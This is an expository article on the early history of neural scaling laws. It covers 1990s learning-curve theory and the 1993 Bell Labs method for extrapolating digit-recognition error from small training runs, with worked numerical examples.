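# Early learning-curve research and the credit for discovering neural scaling laws

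## Learning curves, power laws and the question of credit

Neural scaling laws are formulas that relate a neural network's error to its number of adjustable parameters and the amounts of data and computing power used to train it. Over wide ranges, error falls as a power law in each of these quantities, which means, roughly, that every tenfold increase cuts the error by the same percentage. Researchers find the laws empirically, by training networks at different scales, measuring the error of each and fitting a curve to the results. They use the laws mainly to predict the behavior of large models from small experiments. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, counts them among the most critical empirical findings in deep learning, the branch of AI that trains many-layered neural networks. Weng considers the core practical question to be how best to divide scarce computing power between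 a larger model and more data.

Researchers disagree about who discovered the laws. Credit usually goes to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues for *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which OpenAI published on January 23, 2020. The survey *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), for example, calls it the foundational work with which the field gained prominence. The Chinese internet company Baidu has an earlier claim. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured power laws in four application areas there, in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) credits the Baidu study with first drawing a contemporary audience to the phenomenon. AT&T Bell Laboratories has an even older claim, because Cortes, Jackel and colleagues extrapolated power laws there to predict the error of digit-recognition networks, in *Learning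 Curves* (1993). Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, believe the Bell Labs paper was the first to model a multilayer network's error in this way, and they credit the OpenAI paper with bringing the subject into the mainstream.

### Error and learning curves

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to make the network's outputs fit a set of examples, such as images of handwritten digits with their correct labels. Training error is the average error on those examples. Test error, or generalization error, is the average error on examples not used in training. The two differ because a network with enough parameters can fit chance patterns in its training examples, or even memorize the examples, without improving on new ones.

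For a network that sorts images into classes, error can be the share of wrong answers. Language models need a finer measure, based on the probability the model assigns to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). If the token that comes next had probability p, the loss on that token is −ln p. The average over a test text is the cross-entropy loss, measured in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a model that gave each token an equal chance would have a loss of ln 50,257, about 10.8 nats. A loss of 3 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token.

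A learning curve plots test error against the number of training examples. For each point, a researcher draws n examples at random, trains a new model on them and measures its test error. Because the result depends on which examples are drawn, Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, define the curve as an average. Let A(S) be the model that a training method A produces from a training set S, and let R(A(S)) be that model's expected error on new examples. The learning curve is the mean of R(A(S)) over all random training sets S of size n, as a function of n. In practice, researchers average over a handful of draws. Viering and Loog point out that researchers should also retune the training method's settings at each size, since the best settings can depend strongly on n and a method tuned at only one size will look worse than it is at the others.

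Unlike a learning curve, a training curve shows the error of one model over one training run, with training time on the horizontal axis. Many neural network researchers call this a learning curve too. Hestness and colleagues separate the two in a footnote, while Kaplan and colleagues use both names for error plotted against training steps. The distinction nearly disappears when a model uses each training example at most once. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, notes that some recent language models are trained this way, so the number of training steps is proportional to the amount of data and the two curves are rescaled versions of each other. When training passes over the same examples many times, each further pass adds training time but no data, so the curves measure different things.

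### Parameters, data and compute

Researchers scale up three quantities, written N, D and C. N is the number of parameters, the standard measure of a model's size. D is the size of the data set, measured in examples or, for language models, in tokens. C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

For the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, Kaplan and colleagues give a simple estimate that ties the three together. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again. Training therefore costs roughly six operations per parameter per token, and if the model uses each token once,

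C ≈ 6 × N × D.

Training a model with one billion parameters on ten billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 operations. Kaplan and colleagues measure compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so this training run takes about 0.7 petaflop-days.

### The power-law formula

Let x be the quantity that grows, whether data, parameters or compute. The basic formula for the error is

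E(x) = E∞ + b / x^α.

E∞ is the irreducible error, which the error approaches as x grows but never goes below. The constant b sets the height of the curve, and the positive exponent α sets how fast the error falls. Some papers, including the Baidu study, include the minus sign in the exponent, so an exponent of −0.35 there corresponds to α = 0.35 here.

Moving the irreducible error to the left side and taking logarithms gives

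log(E(x) − E∞) = log b − α log x,

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −α. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, the part of the error above E∞ therefore falls along a straight line. That part is the reducible error.

A hypothetical classifier with an irreducible error of 5%, b = 1 and an exponent of 0.5 would have an error of 15% with 100 training examples, 6% with 10,000 and 5.1% with a million. Its reducible error at those sizes would be 10%, 1% and 0.1%, a tenfold drop for every hundredfold increase in data. On log-log axes, the reducible error follows a straight line, while the total error flattens toward 5%.

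Researchers don't know the irreducible error in advance, so they have to estimate it from the same measurements that give them the exponent, and a bad estimate makes the exponent wrong too. Suppose someone measures the invented classifier at 100 and 10,000 examples and assumes that its error can fall to zero. A straight line through 15% and 6% gives an exponent of about 0.2 instead of 0.5. Extended to a million examples, the line predicts an error of 2.4%, less than half the true figure.

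What counts as "irreducible" error also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. Hutter attributes the constant to noise in the data, which no model can predict, and to a mismatch between the model and what it has to represent, which a better model can reduce. Hestness and colleagues trained translation networks of fixed size on growing amounts of text and interpreted the constant as the error at which a network has exhausted its capacity. A larger network can lower that error. Kaplan and colleagues include no such constant in their main formulas, although they acknowledge that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

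Even with a well-chosen constant, the formula does not fit the whole curve. Hestness and colleagues describe three regions. With very little data, a model does hardly better than the best guess, and its error barely changes. Next comes the power-law region, followed by one in which irreducible error dominates. *Scaling laws literature review* (Villalobos, 2023), a survey of dozens of papers for the research group Epoch AI, concludes that a basic power law models the middle region well but not the transitions at either end. Adding E∞ accounts for the flattening at the large end but not the plateau at the small end, so measurements from models that are still close to guessing can distort a fit.

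### What an exponent means

To halve the reducible error, x has to grow by a factor k such that k^α = 2, so k = 2^(1/α). A small change in α can change k greatly.

| Exponent | Increase in data that halves the reducible error | Drop in reducible error when data doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 29% |
| 0.35 | about 7 times | 22% |
| 0.07 | about 20,000 times | 5% |

According to Hutter, theory typically yields exponents of 1 or 0.5 for models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. The other two exponents mark the ends of the range that Hestness and colleagues usually found on real tasks. To halve its reducible error, a team with 10,000 labeled images needs 20,000 in total if the exponent is 1, 40,000 if it is 0.5, and 200 million if it is 0.07.

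The same arithmetic applies to model size and compute. Kaplan and colleagues report an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, so doubling the size of a model multiplies its loss by 0.95. Their exponent for compute is 0.050, so halving the loss would take about a million (2^20) times as much compute. With exponents this small, loss falls regularly, but large reductions require very large increases in model size or compute.

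Exponents for different measures of error are hard to compare, however. Cutting a classifier's error rate from 10% to 5% halves its mistakes, whereas cutting a language model's loss from 3 nats to 1.5 more than quadruples the typical probability it gives the correct token, from 5% to 22%. A low exponent for cross-entropy loss does not by itself mean that extra scale has little practical value.

Exponents also matter when choosing between methods. If one method has lower error on a small data set but the other has a steeper curve, the curves may cross, and the second method will then have lower error on large data sets. Viering and Loog use a pair of crossing curves to argue against summarizing a method in a single number. Caballero and colleagues observe that the methods that do best at small scale are often not the best at large scale. A researcher who can do only one large training run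 therefore has a strong reason to want the whole curve.

### Four claims under one name

The phrase "discovering scaling laws" can refer to any of four claims:

1. Test error follows a power law in the amount of training data.
2. Researchers can extrapolate that power law from small training runs and so predict the error of larger ones.
3. Error also follows a power law in model size and in compute.
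4. The fitted law determines how to spend a fixed compute budget, by giving the split between model size and data that produces the lowest loss, known as the compute-optimal allocation.

None of these follows automatically from the one before. A power law that fits existing measurements may still fail as a forecast. The basic formula has three adjustable constants, so it can usually match a smoothly flattening curve through three points exactly, and such a match is weak evidence. Viering and Loog therefore advise researchers to fit the curve to some training-set sizes and check its predictions on others. Caballero and colleagues do this, and every plot of a fit in their paper includes points they kept out of the fitting, mostly at larger scales. The claim about extrapolation needs this kind of evidence, in which researchers fix a prediction in advance and then compare it with the result of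 a larger run.

Extending the law to model size and compute takes new experiments, because training a single network on ever more data does not show what a larger network would do. The experiments must also avoid a shortage of any one ingredient, which could hide the effect of another. Kaplan and colleagues state that each of their power laws, for model size, data and compute, holds when the other two factors are not bottlenecks, so a larger model lowers the loss as predicted only if there is enough data to train it. Caballero and colleagues credit Rosenfeld and colleagues, in 2019, with showing that the formula holds for model size, and Kaplan and colleagues with showing that it holds for compute. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* cites the same two papers in the same order, but traces the general idea of studying power laws in model size back to at least the 1980s.

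The claim about budgets is the hardest to support with data. Since compute is roughly 6 × N × D, a fixed budget fixes the product of model size (N) and data (D), so doubling the model means halving the number of tokens. The lowest loss lies somewhere between a tiny model with more text than it can use and a huge model that has barely begun to train. To locate it, a researcher needs a formula for the loss as a function of N and D together, because separate power laws for each do not show how a shortage of one combines with a shortage of the other. The best split is also sensitive to how the exponent for model size compares with the exponent for data, so two teams can agree that loss follows power laws in both and still recommend very different models for the same budget.

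## What theory predicted about learning curves around 1990

By 1993, when Cortes and colleagues extrapolated learning curves at Bell Labs, theorists had already published predictions about the shape of such curves. Many of the predicted curves were power laws, usually with an exponent of 1 or 0.5. The predictions came from two research programmes. Researchers in computational learning theory wanted guarantees, so they studied how large the test error could be in the worst case after a given number of training examples. Researchers in statistical mechanics and asymptotic statistics calculated the error that a typical network reaches on typical data.

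### Worst-case bounds

A guarantee requires some measure of a network's flexibility, because if a network can fit any labels, fitting the right ones is no evidence that it has learned a rule. The standard measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A network "shatters" a set of points if it can reproduce every possible labeling of them as +1 or −1 by changing its weights. Its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. A straight line can divide the three corners of a triangle in all eight possible ways, but it cannot divide any four points in all sixteen, so straight lines in a plane have a VC dimension of 3.

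Baum and Haussler (1989), in *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, showed that the VC dimension of a network is closely related to its number of weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, they concluded that a network with W weights needs about W/ε examples to reach a test error of ε. For 90% accuracy, that means ten examples per weight, which matched an existing rule of thumb that they thought worked fairly well in practice. But for a network with 1,000 weights and 50 computing units, their theorem requires about 3.1 million examples to guarantee 90% accuracy, compared with 10,000 under the rule of thumb.

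*Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (conference paper 1994, journal article 1996), expresses the VC results as learning curves. Let d be the VC dimension and t the number of training examples. If some setting of the weights makes no errors, the test error is at most about d/t. If no setting is perfect, the test error exceeds the best achievable error by at most about √(d/t). Both bounds omit logarithmic factors, and their exponents are 1 and 0.5.

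These bounds hold for every distribution of inputs. Nobody can improve them much without assuming something about the data, because for any type of network, some distribution brings the error close to the bound. On real data, however, the error may be far below the bound, and the learning curve may have a different shape. Haussler and colleagues warn that the universal bounds can give the impression that real learning curves are universal too. They cite experiments in which networks with more weights than training examples learned to recognize handwritten characters. With so few examples, the VC bound on the error exceeds 100%, so it is uninformative.

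Cohn and Tesauro (1992), in *How Tight Are the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Bounds?*, compared the bounds with experiments. On some tasks the average error fell as 1/t, with a constant closely related to the one in the bound. On others it fell exponentially, which is faster than any power law.

### Typical learning curves

Physicists use statistical mechanics to predict how a magnet behaves. They count how many arrangements of its atoms have each energy instead of following each atom. Around 1990, physicists applied the same method to neural networks by counting how many settings of the weights have each test error, then working out which settings would remain plausible after training on random examples.

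Amari, Fujita and Shinomoto (1992), in *Four Types of Learning Curves*, used this approach for machines that make decisions. A "teacher" supplies the correct answers, with or without noise, and the learner is either deterministic or stochastic, meaning that it gives its answers with certain probabilities. They found four possible forms for the error at large t, where a and c are constants:

| Teacher's answers | Learner | Error after t examples | Exponent |
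|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | Deterministic, one correct parameter setting | a/t | 1 |
| Noiseless | Deterministic, a whole region of correct settings | a/t² | 2 |
| Noisy | Deterministic | a/√t | 0.5 |
| Noisy | Stochastic | c + a/t | 1 |

Noise can lower the exponent from 1 to 0.5 because it makes wrong settings harder to rule out. Suppose a wrong setting differs from the right one on a fraction δ of inputs. Without noise, a single example from that fraction rules out the wrong setting, and the learner should see one within about 1/δ examples. With noise, a single disagreement could be due to the noise, so the learner has to detect a small difference in error rates, which takes about 1/δ² examples.

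The lowest exponent in the table is 0.5. Baidu's 2017 measurements usually gave smaller exponents, so error on real tasks fell much more slowly than in any of the four types.

The four types rest on the annealed approximation, a simplification physicists use to make the averaging tractable. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, tested it against a more exact method on several single-layer networks. The approximation worked very well for rules the network could represent perfectly, but generally gave the wrong shape of curve for rules the network could only approximate. Most practical tasks probably involve rules of the second kind, which limits how far the table applies to them.

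Seung and colleagues also found that the number of examples needed for a substantial fall in error grows in proportion to the number of weights. They showed that the error of smooth networks, whose weights and outputs vary continuously, eventually follows an inverse power law. Networks with abrupt responses or restricted weights can behave differently, and some jump from poor to perfect performance.

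### Sudden drops and other exponents

Haussler and colleagues made part of this physics rigorous for networks with a finite number of possible weight settings. They consider a learner that may choose any setting that agrees with all its training examples. A setting with test error ε agrees with one random example with probability 1 − ε, and with t examples with probability (1 − ε)^t. The simplest bound treats every setting worse than ε as if its error were exactly ε, and multiplies this probability by the total number of settings. Haussler and colleagues instead group the settings by their actual errors, and multiply the number in each group by the probability that a setting with that error agrees with all t examples. This gives the expected number of settings in each group that agree with all the examples. The learner's error is very unlikely to exceed the largest error at which any such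 settings are expected.

They apply this to the Ising perceptron, a single-layer network whose weights can only be +1 or −1. With N weights, their bound falls slowly at first and then drops to zero at about 1.448N examples. The standard bounds guarantee perfect performance only after on the order of N^1.5 examples. For N = 1,000, that is 1,448 examples under their bound and roughly 30,000 under the standard ones.

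Counting the settings explains the jump. With 1,000 weights, a setting with 146 wrong weights has an error of about 25%. About 10^179 such settings exist, but each has less than one chance in 10^180 of fitting all 1,448 examples. A setting with a single wrong weight has an error of only 2%, so it is far more likely to fit them all, but there are just 1,000 such settings, and by then the examples have almost certainly ruled out every one. Once the examples have eliminated the settings with errors around 25%, only the correct setting is left.

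The jump occurs only when the task is almost perfectly learnable. Haussler and colleagues removed the settings closest to the correct one, so the learner could no longer reach zero error. When the best remaining setting had an error above about 1.2%, the jump disappeared and the bound fell smoothly.

The same method yields exponents other than 1 and 0.5. Let Δ be the amount by which a setting's error exceeds the best achievable error. Two quantities determine the curve near Δ = 0: the logarithm of the number of settings with that error, suitably scaled, and how often those settings disagree with the best one. If their product shrinks as Δ^x, with x below 2, the bound on the excess error falls with an exponent of

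1 / (2 − x).

The exponent is 0.5 when x is 0, 2/3 when x is 0.5, and 1 when x is 1, so a task that cannot be learned perfectly can have an exponent between 0.5 and 1. For an Ising perceptron with noisy inputs, a crude count of the settings gives a bound with exponent 2/3, and a finer count raises the exponent to 2, apart from a logarithmic factor. The usual worst-case reasoning gives an exponent of 0.5 for the same problem. Neither of the two quantities can grow without limit as Δ shrinks, so x cannot be negative, and this theory does not allow exponents below 0.5 either.

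The method requires knowing the distribution of the inputs, which nobody knows for photographs or text, so Haussler and colleagues call their theory "descriptive rather than prescriptive." It also covers mainly finite sets of weight settings, whereas ordinary networks have continuous weights. For infinite sets, they knew of few natural examples whose learning curves were not power laws.

### Amari and Murata's formula

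In *Statistical Theory of Learning Curves Under Entropic Loss Criterion*, Amari and Murata (1993) derived both the exponent and the constant in the power law. They used asymptotic statistics, the study of how estimates behave as the number of observations becomes very large. They considered networks that output probabilities, and they measured error by cross-entropy loss, which they call entropic loss.

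Suppose that a teacher network produces random answers according to its own output probabilities, and that a student network of the same design learns from t of these examples. If the student has m adjustable parameters, then on average, for large t,

test loss = H0 + m/2t,

training loss = H0 − m/2t.

H0 is the entropy of the teacher's answers. It is the irreducible error, because the answers are partly random and even the teacher would have this loss. The test loss has the basic power-law form with an exponent of 1 and a constant of m/2.

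Amari, Murata and colleagues (1997), in *Asymptotic Statistical Theory of Overtraining and Cross-Validation*, set out the reasoning, which has three steps:

1. The training examples are a random sample, so the student's parameters end up close to the teacher's but not equal to them. With many examples, the deviations follow a normal distribution. In suitable units, each parameter's deviation has a variance of 1/t.
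2. The test loss is lowest at the teacher's parameters and rises around them like the sides of a bowl. In the same units, a deviation of δ in one parameter adds δ²/2 to the loss. The average of δ² is 1/t, so each parameter adds 1/2t, and m parameters add m/2t.
3. The training loss forms a bowl of nearly the same shape, but its lowest point is at the student's parameters, because training has moved them there. At the teacher's parameters the average training loss is H0. At the student's it is therefore lower by m/2t.

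A student with 1,000 parameters and 10,000 examples has an expected excess loss of 1,000/(2 × 10,000), or 0.05 nats. If H0 is 0.50, the test loss is 0.55 and the training loss is 0.45. With 20,000 examples, the test loss falls to 0.525 and the training loss rises to 0.475. The two curves approach H0 from opposite sides, a pattern that the Bell Labs method of 1993 also uses.

With 2,000 parameters and the original 10,000 examples, the excess loss doubles to 0.1. In this formula, more parameters mean more error at a fixed amount of data. Kaplan and colleagues later found the opposite for language models, whose loss fell as they grew.

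The difference arises mainly because the formula assumes that the student can match the teacher exactly. If a network can already represent the true rule, more parameters cannot lower H0 and only give the network more ways to fit chance patterns. The formula also assumes that t is much larger than m, that training reaches the minimum of the training loss, and that each parameter has its own distinct effect on the output. This last condition may not hold when the student is much larger than the teacher, because some of the student's units are redundant.

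Murata, Yoshizawa and Amari (1992), in *Learning Curves, Model Selection and Complexity of Neural Networks*, dropped the assumption of a perfect match. They replaced H0 with the lowest loss the network can achieve and m with a measure of effective complexity, and they included a further term for the randomness of step-by-step training. In this version, a larger network can help because it may have a lower achievable loss.

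Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that one network has 1,000 parameters and an achievable loss of 0.60, while another has 2,000 parameters and an achievable loss of 0.52, and that each network's effective complexity equals its number of parameters. The smaller network has the lower test loss with 5,000 examples (0.70 versus 0.72), but the larger one does with 10,000 (0.62 versus 0.65). Murata and colleagues turned this trade-off between achievable loss and complexity into a criterion for choosing a network's size from its training loss and estimated complexity. The criterion works only when the smaller network is a special case of the larger one. Their theory does not include a rule for how quickly the achievable loss falls as a network grows, so it does not provide a scaling law for model size.

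Amari and Murata's formula and a companion result were both called "universal" because neither depends on how the network's units are connected. The companion result, in Amari's *A universal theorem on learning curves* (1993), applies to machines that learn yes-or-no answers without noise. For a machine with d parameters, the average entropic error falls to zero as d/t, where t is the number of training examples.

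### "Universal asymptotic scaling laws"

Around 1995, Müller, Finke and colleagues tested the formula on a CM5, a parallel supercomputer, in *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*. The first sentence of their abstract refers to the "universal asymptotic scaling laws" of Amari and colleagues, so the term "scaling law" was in use for neural network learning curves some 25 years before the OpenAI paper. Müller and colleagues used it for the rate at which error changes with the number of training examples, and did not study compute.

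They gave a teacher network random weights, used it to label random inputs, and trained student networks of the same design on the labeled inputs. The largest network had 256 parameters, and the largest training set had 32,768 examples. For each teacher, they averaged the results over 128 to 512 training sets and measured test loss on 100,000 further examples. A single curve took three to five hours of computing.

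With enough examples, the results agreed well with theory for some networks. The formula predicts that test loss plotted against 1/t is a straight line with a slope of m/2. For a network with 108 parameters, the predicted slope was 54 and the measured slope was 57. For one with 212 parameters, the prediction was 106 and the measurement was 104. The agreement was weaker for a network with layers of 16, 8 and 4 units. Its layer sizes imply 172 parameters and a slope of 86, but the measured slope was 98.

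The 108-parameter network followed the formula only above about 3,000 examples, or 28 per parameter. Below about 400 examples, its slope was 24, less than half the predicted value. Müller and colleagues attribute this to the hidden units, which lie between input and output. With little data, these units do not yet specialize in different parts of the task, so the network behaves as if it had fewer parameters. As they begin to specialize, the loss falls faster than 1/t, and an additional term proportional to 1/t² describes the curve until the 1/t law holds. For the largest networks, 32,768 examples were too few for the simple formula to hold.

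Müller and colleagues expected practitioners to see this faster decline in "almost all practical situations". Later measurements on real tasks showed much slower declines. Their experiment could not have shown this, because the student always had the same design as the teacher and could represent its rule exactly. They left tests on a practical application for future work.

The 1997 paper on overtraining used the same kind of simulation and found that the training procedure can change the apparent exponent. The researchers stopped each training run when test loss was lowest, instead of continuing until training loss reached its minimum. A single power law fitted to the whole curve then had an exponent of 0.49. The 1/t formula fit better only at large t, and the paper notes that practical data sets are often too small to reach that range.

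### Error and training time

Other theorists found power laws in training curves rather than learning curves. In *Asymptotic Convergence of Backpropagation*, Ahmad, Tesauro and He (1989) found that late in training, when a network's outputs are already close to their targets, the training error is inversely proportional to training time, so doubling the training time halves the error.

The cause is the S-shaped function that converts a unit's input into an output between 0 and 1. As the output approaches either end, the function flattens, and each training step changes the output less. If η is the gap between output and target, and the error is η², the gap shrinks at a rate proportional to η³. The gap therefore falls as one over the square root of training time, and the error falls as one over training time. With a function based on the arctangent, which flattens differently, the error falls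 only as one over the square root of training time.

Ahmad and colleagues checked the result on networks trained to detect whether most of their inputs were on. In single-layer networks, the measured slopes on logarithmic axes were within a few percent of the predicted −1. Networks with 3, 10 and 50 hidden units behaved approximately the same way. Adding momentum, a common way to speed up training, did not change the exponent.

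These experiments measured error only on the training examples, and Ahmad and colleagues name test error as a question for later work. Their power law therefore does not predict the effect of more data. Error also does not always follow a power law in training time. Krogh and Hertz analyzed a single-layer linear network and found a power law only when the number of examples exactly equals the number of weights. Otherwise, the network approaches its final error exponentially.

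## The Bell Labs method of 1993

While theorists were deriving learning curves for idealized networks, Cortes and colleagues used learning curves to decide which networks were worth training on a large data set. Their method fits power laws to the errors from a few small training runs and extrapolates them to the full data set. They presented it at the 1993 conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), and the proceedings appeared in 1994.

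The five researchers, Corinna Cortes, Lawrence Jackel, Sara Solla, Vladimir Vapnik and John Denker, worked at AT&T Bell Laboratories in Holmdel, New Jersey. Between them they knew both lines of theory from around 1990. Vapnik had co-created the VC dimension, and Solla had trained in statistical physics, according to the Simons Foundation's short biography *Sara Solla, Ph.D.* Their colleague Urs Muller (2018) counts about 30 people in machine learning at Holmdel around 1990 in his lecture on those years, *Deep Learning*.

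### The cost of choosing a network

The Holmdel group trained networks to read handwritten digits, and its data sets grew quickly. Muller recalls an original collection of about 300 digits. *Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 paper by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, describes two later collections, one with 7,064 training digits from handwritten zip codes and one with 60,000 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

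Training took longer as the data sets and networks grew. LeCun and colleagues report that, on a Sparc 10 workstation, training took 3 days for LeNet 1, a small network designed for images, and 20 days for its much larger successor, LeNet 5. Cortes and colleagues expected one new network to need three weeks on the full data set. A designer could vary the number of layers, the units in each layer and the connections between them, which gave far more candidate networks than anyone could train when each took days or weeks.

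Training every candidate on a small part of the data and keeping the best is a shortcut that can pick the wrong network for the full data set. Cortes and colleagues illustrate this with a sketch of three hypothetical learning curves, in which the network with the lowest error at 10,000 examples is no longer the best choice once the data set exceeds 15,000.

### Using training error to find the constants

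The method uses training error as well as test error, because the two approach the same value from opposite sides as the training set grows. If l is the number of training examples, the general model is

test error = a + b/l^α,

training error = a − c/l^β.

The constant a is the irreducible error of this particular network. Cortes and colleagues then simplify the model by setting c equal to b and β equal to α, which makes the two curves mirror images of each other around a. Adding them and subtracting them gives

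test error + training error = 2a,

test error − training error = 2b/l^α.

The sum is the same at every size, and half of it is a. Taking logarithms of the difference gives

log(test error − training error) = log 2b − α log l,

so on logarithmic axes the difference falls along a straight line. The slope of the line gives α and its height gives b.

The irreducible error a cancels out of the difference between the two errors, so the researcher can measure α without estimating a first. Two training-set sizes are enough to determine all three constants, and a third provides a check. With test errors alone, the researcher would need three sizes just to determine the constants.

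The assumption that b equals c is convenient but not essential. For classifiers that violated it, Cortes and colleagues found that the difference still followed a straight line, and the line's height gives b + c. The researcher can then look for values of b and c that add up to this total and keep c × test error + b × training error constant as the training set grows. Dividing that constant by b + c gives a.

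Amari and Murata's formula has the same mirror-image form but fixes the exponent at 1 and sets b to half the number of parameters. Cortes and colleagues left both constants to be measured. They cited the statistical mechanics of Seung and colleagues as theoretical support, and took it to predict symmetric curves with an exponent between 0.5 and 1 for networks with many weights.

Training and test error can converge only if the training and test examples come from the same source, and the examples in NIST's original data sets came from different ones. According to LeCun and colleagues, paid census workers had written the training digits and high school students had written the test digits. Many competitors in a NIST contest had error rates below 1% on digits held back from the training set but did much worse on the test set. Cortes and colleagues used an equal mixture of the two sets for their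 largest experiment.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train the network on several training sets of intermediate size, and measure its test and training errors at each size.
2. Plot the logarithm of the sum of the two errors, and the logarithm of their difference, against the logarithm of the training-set size.
3. Fit a straight line to each plot and extract a, b and α.
4. Use these constants to extend the learning curves to the full size of the data set.

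### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Suppose a researcher trains a network on 1,000 and 4,000 examples and wants to predict its error at 64,000.

| Training examples | Test error | Training error | Half the sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 4,000 (measured) | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 64,000 (predicted) | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

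Half the sum is 0.08 at both measured sizes, so a = 0.08. The difference halves when the number of examples quadruples, so 4^α = 2 and α = 0.5. Going from 4,000 to 64,000 examples is a sixteenfold increase, so the difference shrinks by a factor of √16 = 4, to 0.01. The test error is a plus half the difference, so its predicted value is 0.08 + 0.005 = 0.085.

Suppose a second network has a test error of 0.090 and a training error of 0.088 at 4,000 examples. Its test error is lower than the first network's at that size, so the shortcut of keeping the current best network would select it. But the average of its two errors is 0.089, and its test error cannot fall below that. With 64,000 examples, the first network should have the lower test error.

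### The experiments

Cortes and colleagues first tested the model on many classifiers that separate two classes with a flat boundary. In the example they show, a classifier with 256 inputs had to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. No flat boundary could do this perfectly on their data, so the irreducible error was above zero. They trained the classifier on ten random training sets of each size and averaged the results.

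They then fitted the two straight lines using training sets of up to 2,560 examples and extended the curves to 15,360, six times as many. They call the prediction "excellent" and attribute its success to how quickly the sum and difference settle into straight lines. The model formally describes only large training sets, but here it already held at intermediate sizes, as it must for the method to save training time. They acknowledge that flat boundaries are inadequate for many real applications.

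The second test used a network with 100 inputs, 10 hidden units, 10 outputs and about 1,100 connections. The task was again digit recognition, which the network could not do perfectly. Averaged over 20 training sets of each size, the sum and difference of its errors followed straight lines from intermediate sizes onward. This result supports the formula for a multilayer network, but Cortes and colleagues do not report an extrapolation for this network.

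The third test was closest to the decision the method was meant to inform. The group already had LeNet, a digit-recognition network with sparse connections. A new version had more feature maps, which are groups of units that detect the same feature in different parts of the image. Training on 12,000 of the 60,000 digits in the full data set showed the researchers that the new network would beat the old one, but they wanted to know by how much before spending three weeks on a full run.

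The Bell Labs researchers fitted the curves to three measurements of the new network. The predicted test error at 60,000 examples was less than half the old network's error, which they took as a strong reason to go ahead. They then trained the new network on all 60,000 digits, and the measured errors agreed well with the predicted ones.

The researchers made the prediction before the full run, so this was a real test of forecasting. But they extrapolated at most fivefold, because they had already trained the network on 12,000 examples. If training time grows in proportion to the number of examples, that smaller run takes about four days instead of three weeks. The experiment also did not test the reversal in the opening sketch, because it was already clear which network was better, and the method predicted only the size of its advantage.

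### Harder tasks had smaller exponents

Cortes and colleagues also plotted the exponent against the irreducible error for three tasks and found that the higher the irreducible error, the smaller the exponent. On harder tasks, the network's error therefore approached a higher final level, and approached it more slowly. None of the theories they considered could explain this pattern.

The exponents in their plot lie between 0.6 and 0.9. A hundredfold increase in data cuts the reducible error about 16-fold if the exponent is 0.6 and about 63-fold if it is 0.9.

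Poor estimates of a would not by themselves create this pattern, because a cancels in the difference between the errors, which is used to find α. The meaning of "harder" is less clear, because difficulty in this sense depends on the classifier as well as the task. Cortes and colleagues could raise or lower the irreducible error by changing the weight decay, a penalty that keeps a classifier's weights small.

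Their tentative explanation was that real classifiers have a limited number of inputs, 256 in this case, whereas the theory describes very large networks. They ran experiments with fewer and more inputs, which supported this explanation, but left the question to further research. Three tasks are too few to establish a general relationship, but the pattern was an early sign that exponents depend on the problem.

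### Limits of the evidence

The paper supports only two of the four claims that people call scaling laws, and only within a narrow range. Test error followed a power law in the amount of data, and the researchers could extrapolate that law to larger training sets. But they show only two extrapolations, both less than tenfold, and judge them from plots without giving a numerical error for either. All the tasks they describe involve handwritten digits, so the results could not show whether the method would work for speech or text.

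Each fit also applies to one fixed network, so the paper contains no law for model size. The old and new LeNets had separate curves, each with its own constants, and the method cannot predict the constants of a third network with still more feature maps. Anyone considering that network would have to train it on several small data sets and fit new curves.

The paper also contains no law for compute. The whole purpose of the work was to save computing time, but it treats training time only as something to reduce. Cortes and colleagues did not plot error against the number of operations or ask how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger network and more data. Their method helps a laboratory choose among networks it has already designed.

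The method also depends on training error, so it works only with training sets too large for the network to fit perfectly. If a network can memorize its whole training set, its training error is zero, and half the sum of the training and test errors is just half the test error. A network with a test error of 2% would then appear to have an irreducible error of 1%, whatever the true value.

### Estimating the noise in a data set

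Cortes (1994) also presented a method of predicting test error in a doctoral thesis at the University of Rochester, *Prediction of generalization ability in learning machines*. The aim was to predict the error of arbitrarily complex classifiers by combining theory with experiment. The thesis adds new calculations of the gap between training and test error for simple learning machines, and new measures of the capacity of real ones. It also introduces the Soft Margin Classifier, which tolerates some errors on the training set and became the basis of the standard support vector machine, a widely used type of classifier.

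A second follow-up, *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality*, applied half of the 1993 method to a different question. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang wanted to find the lowest error any learning machine could reach on a given data set. They estimated each machine's irreducible error as the average of its training and test errors, and repeated this with machines of increasing capacity. Once a machine is flexible enough to represent the true rule, its irreducible error should come only from noise in the data.

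Their data came from AT&T's long-distance telephone network. The task was to use 21 days of error records from a communication path to predict whether the path would have trouble in the following week. They had 16,325 examples, and always predicting "no trouble" would be wrong on about 33% of them.

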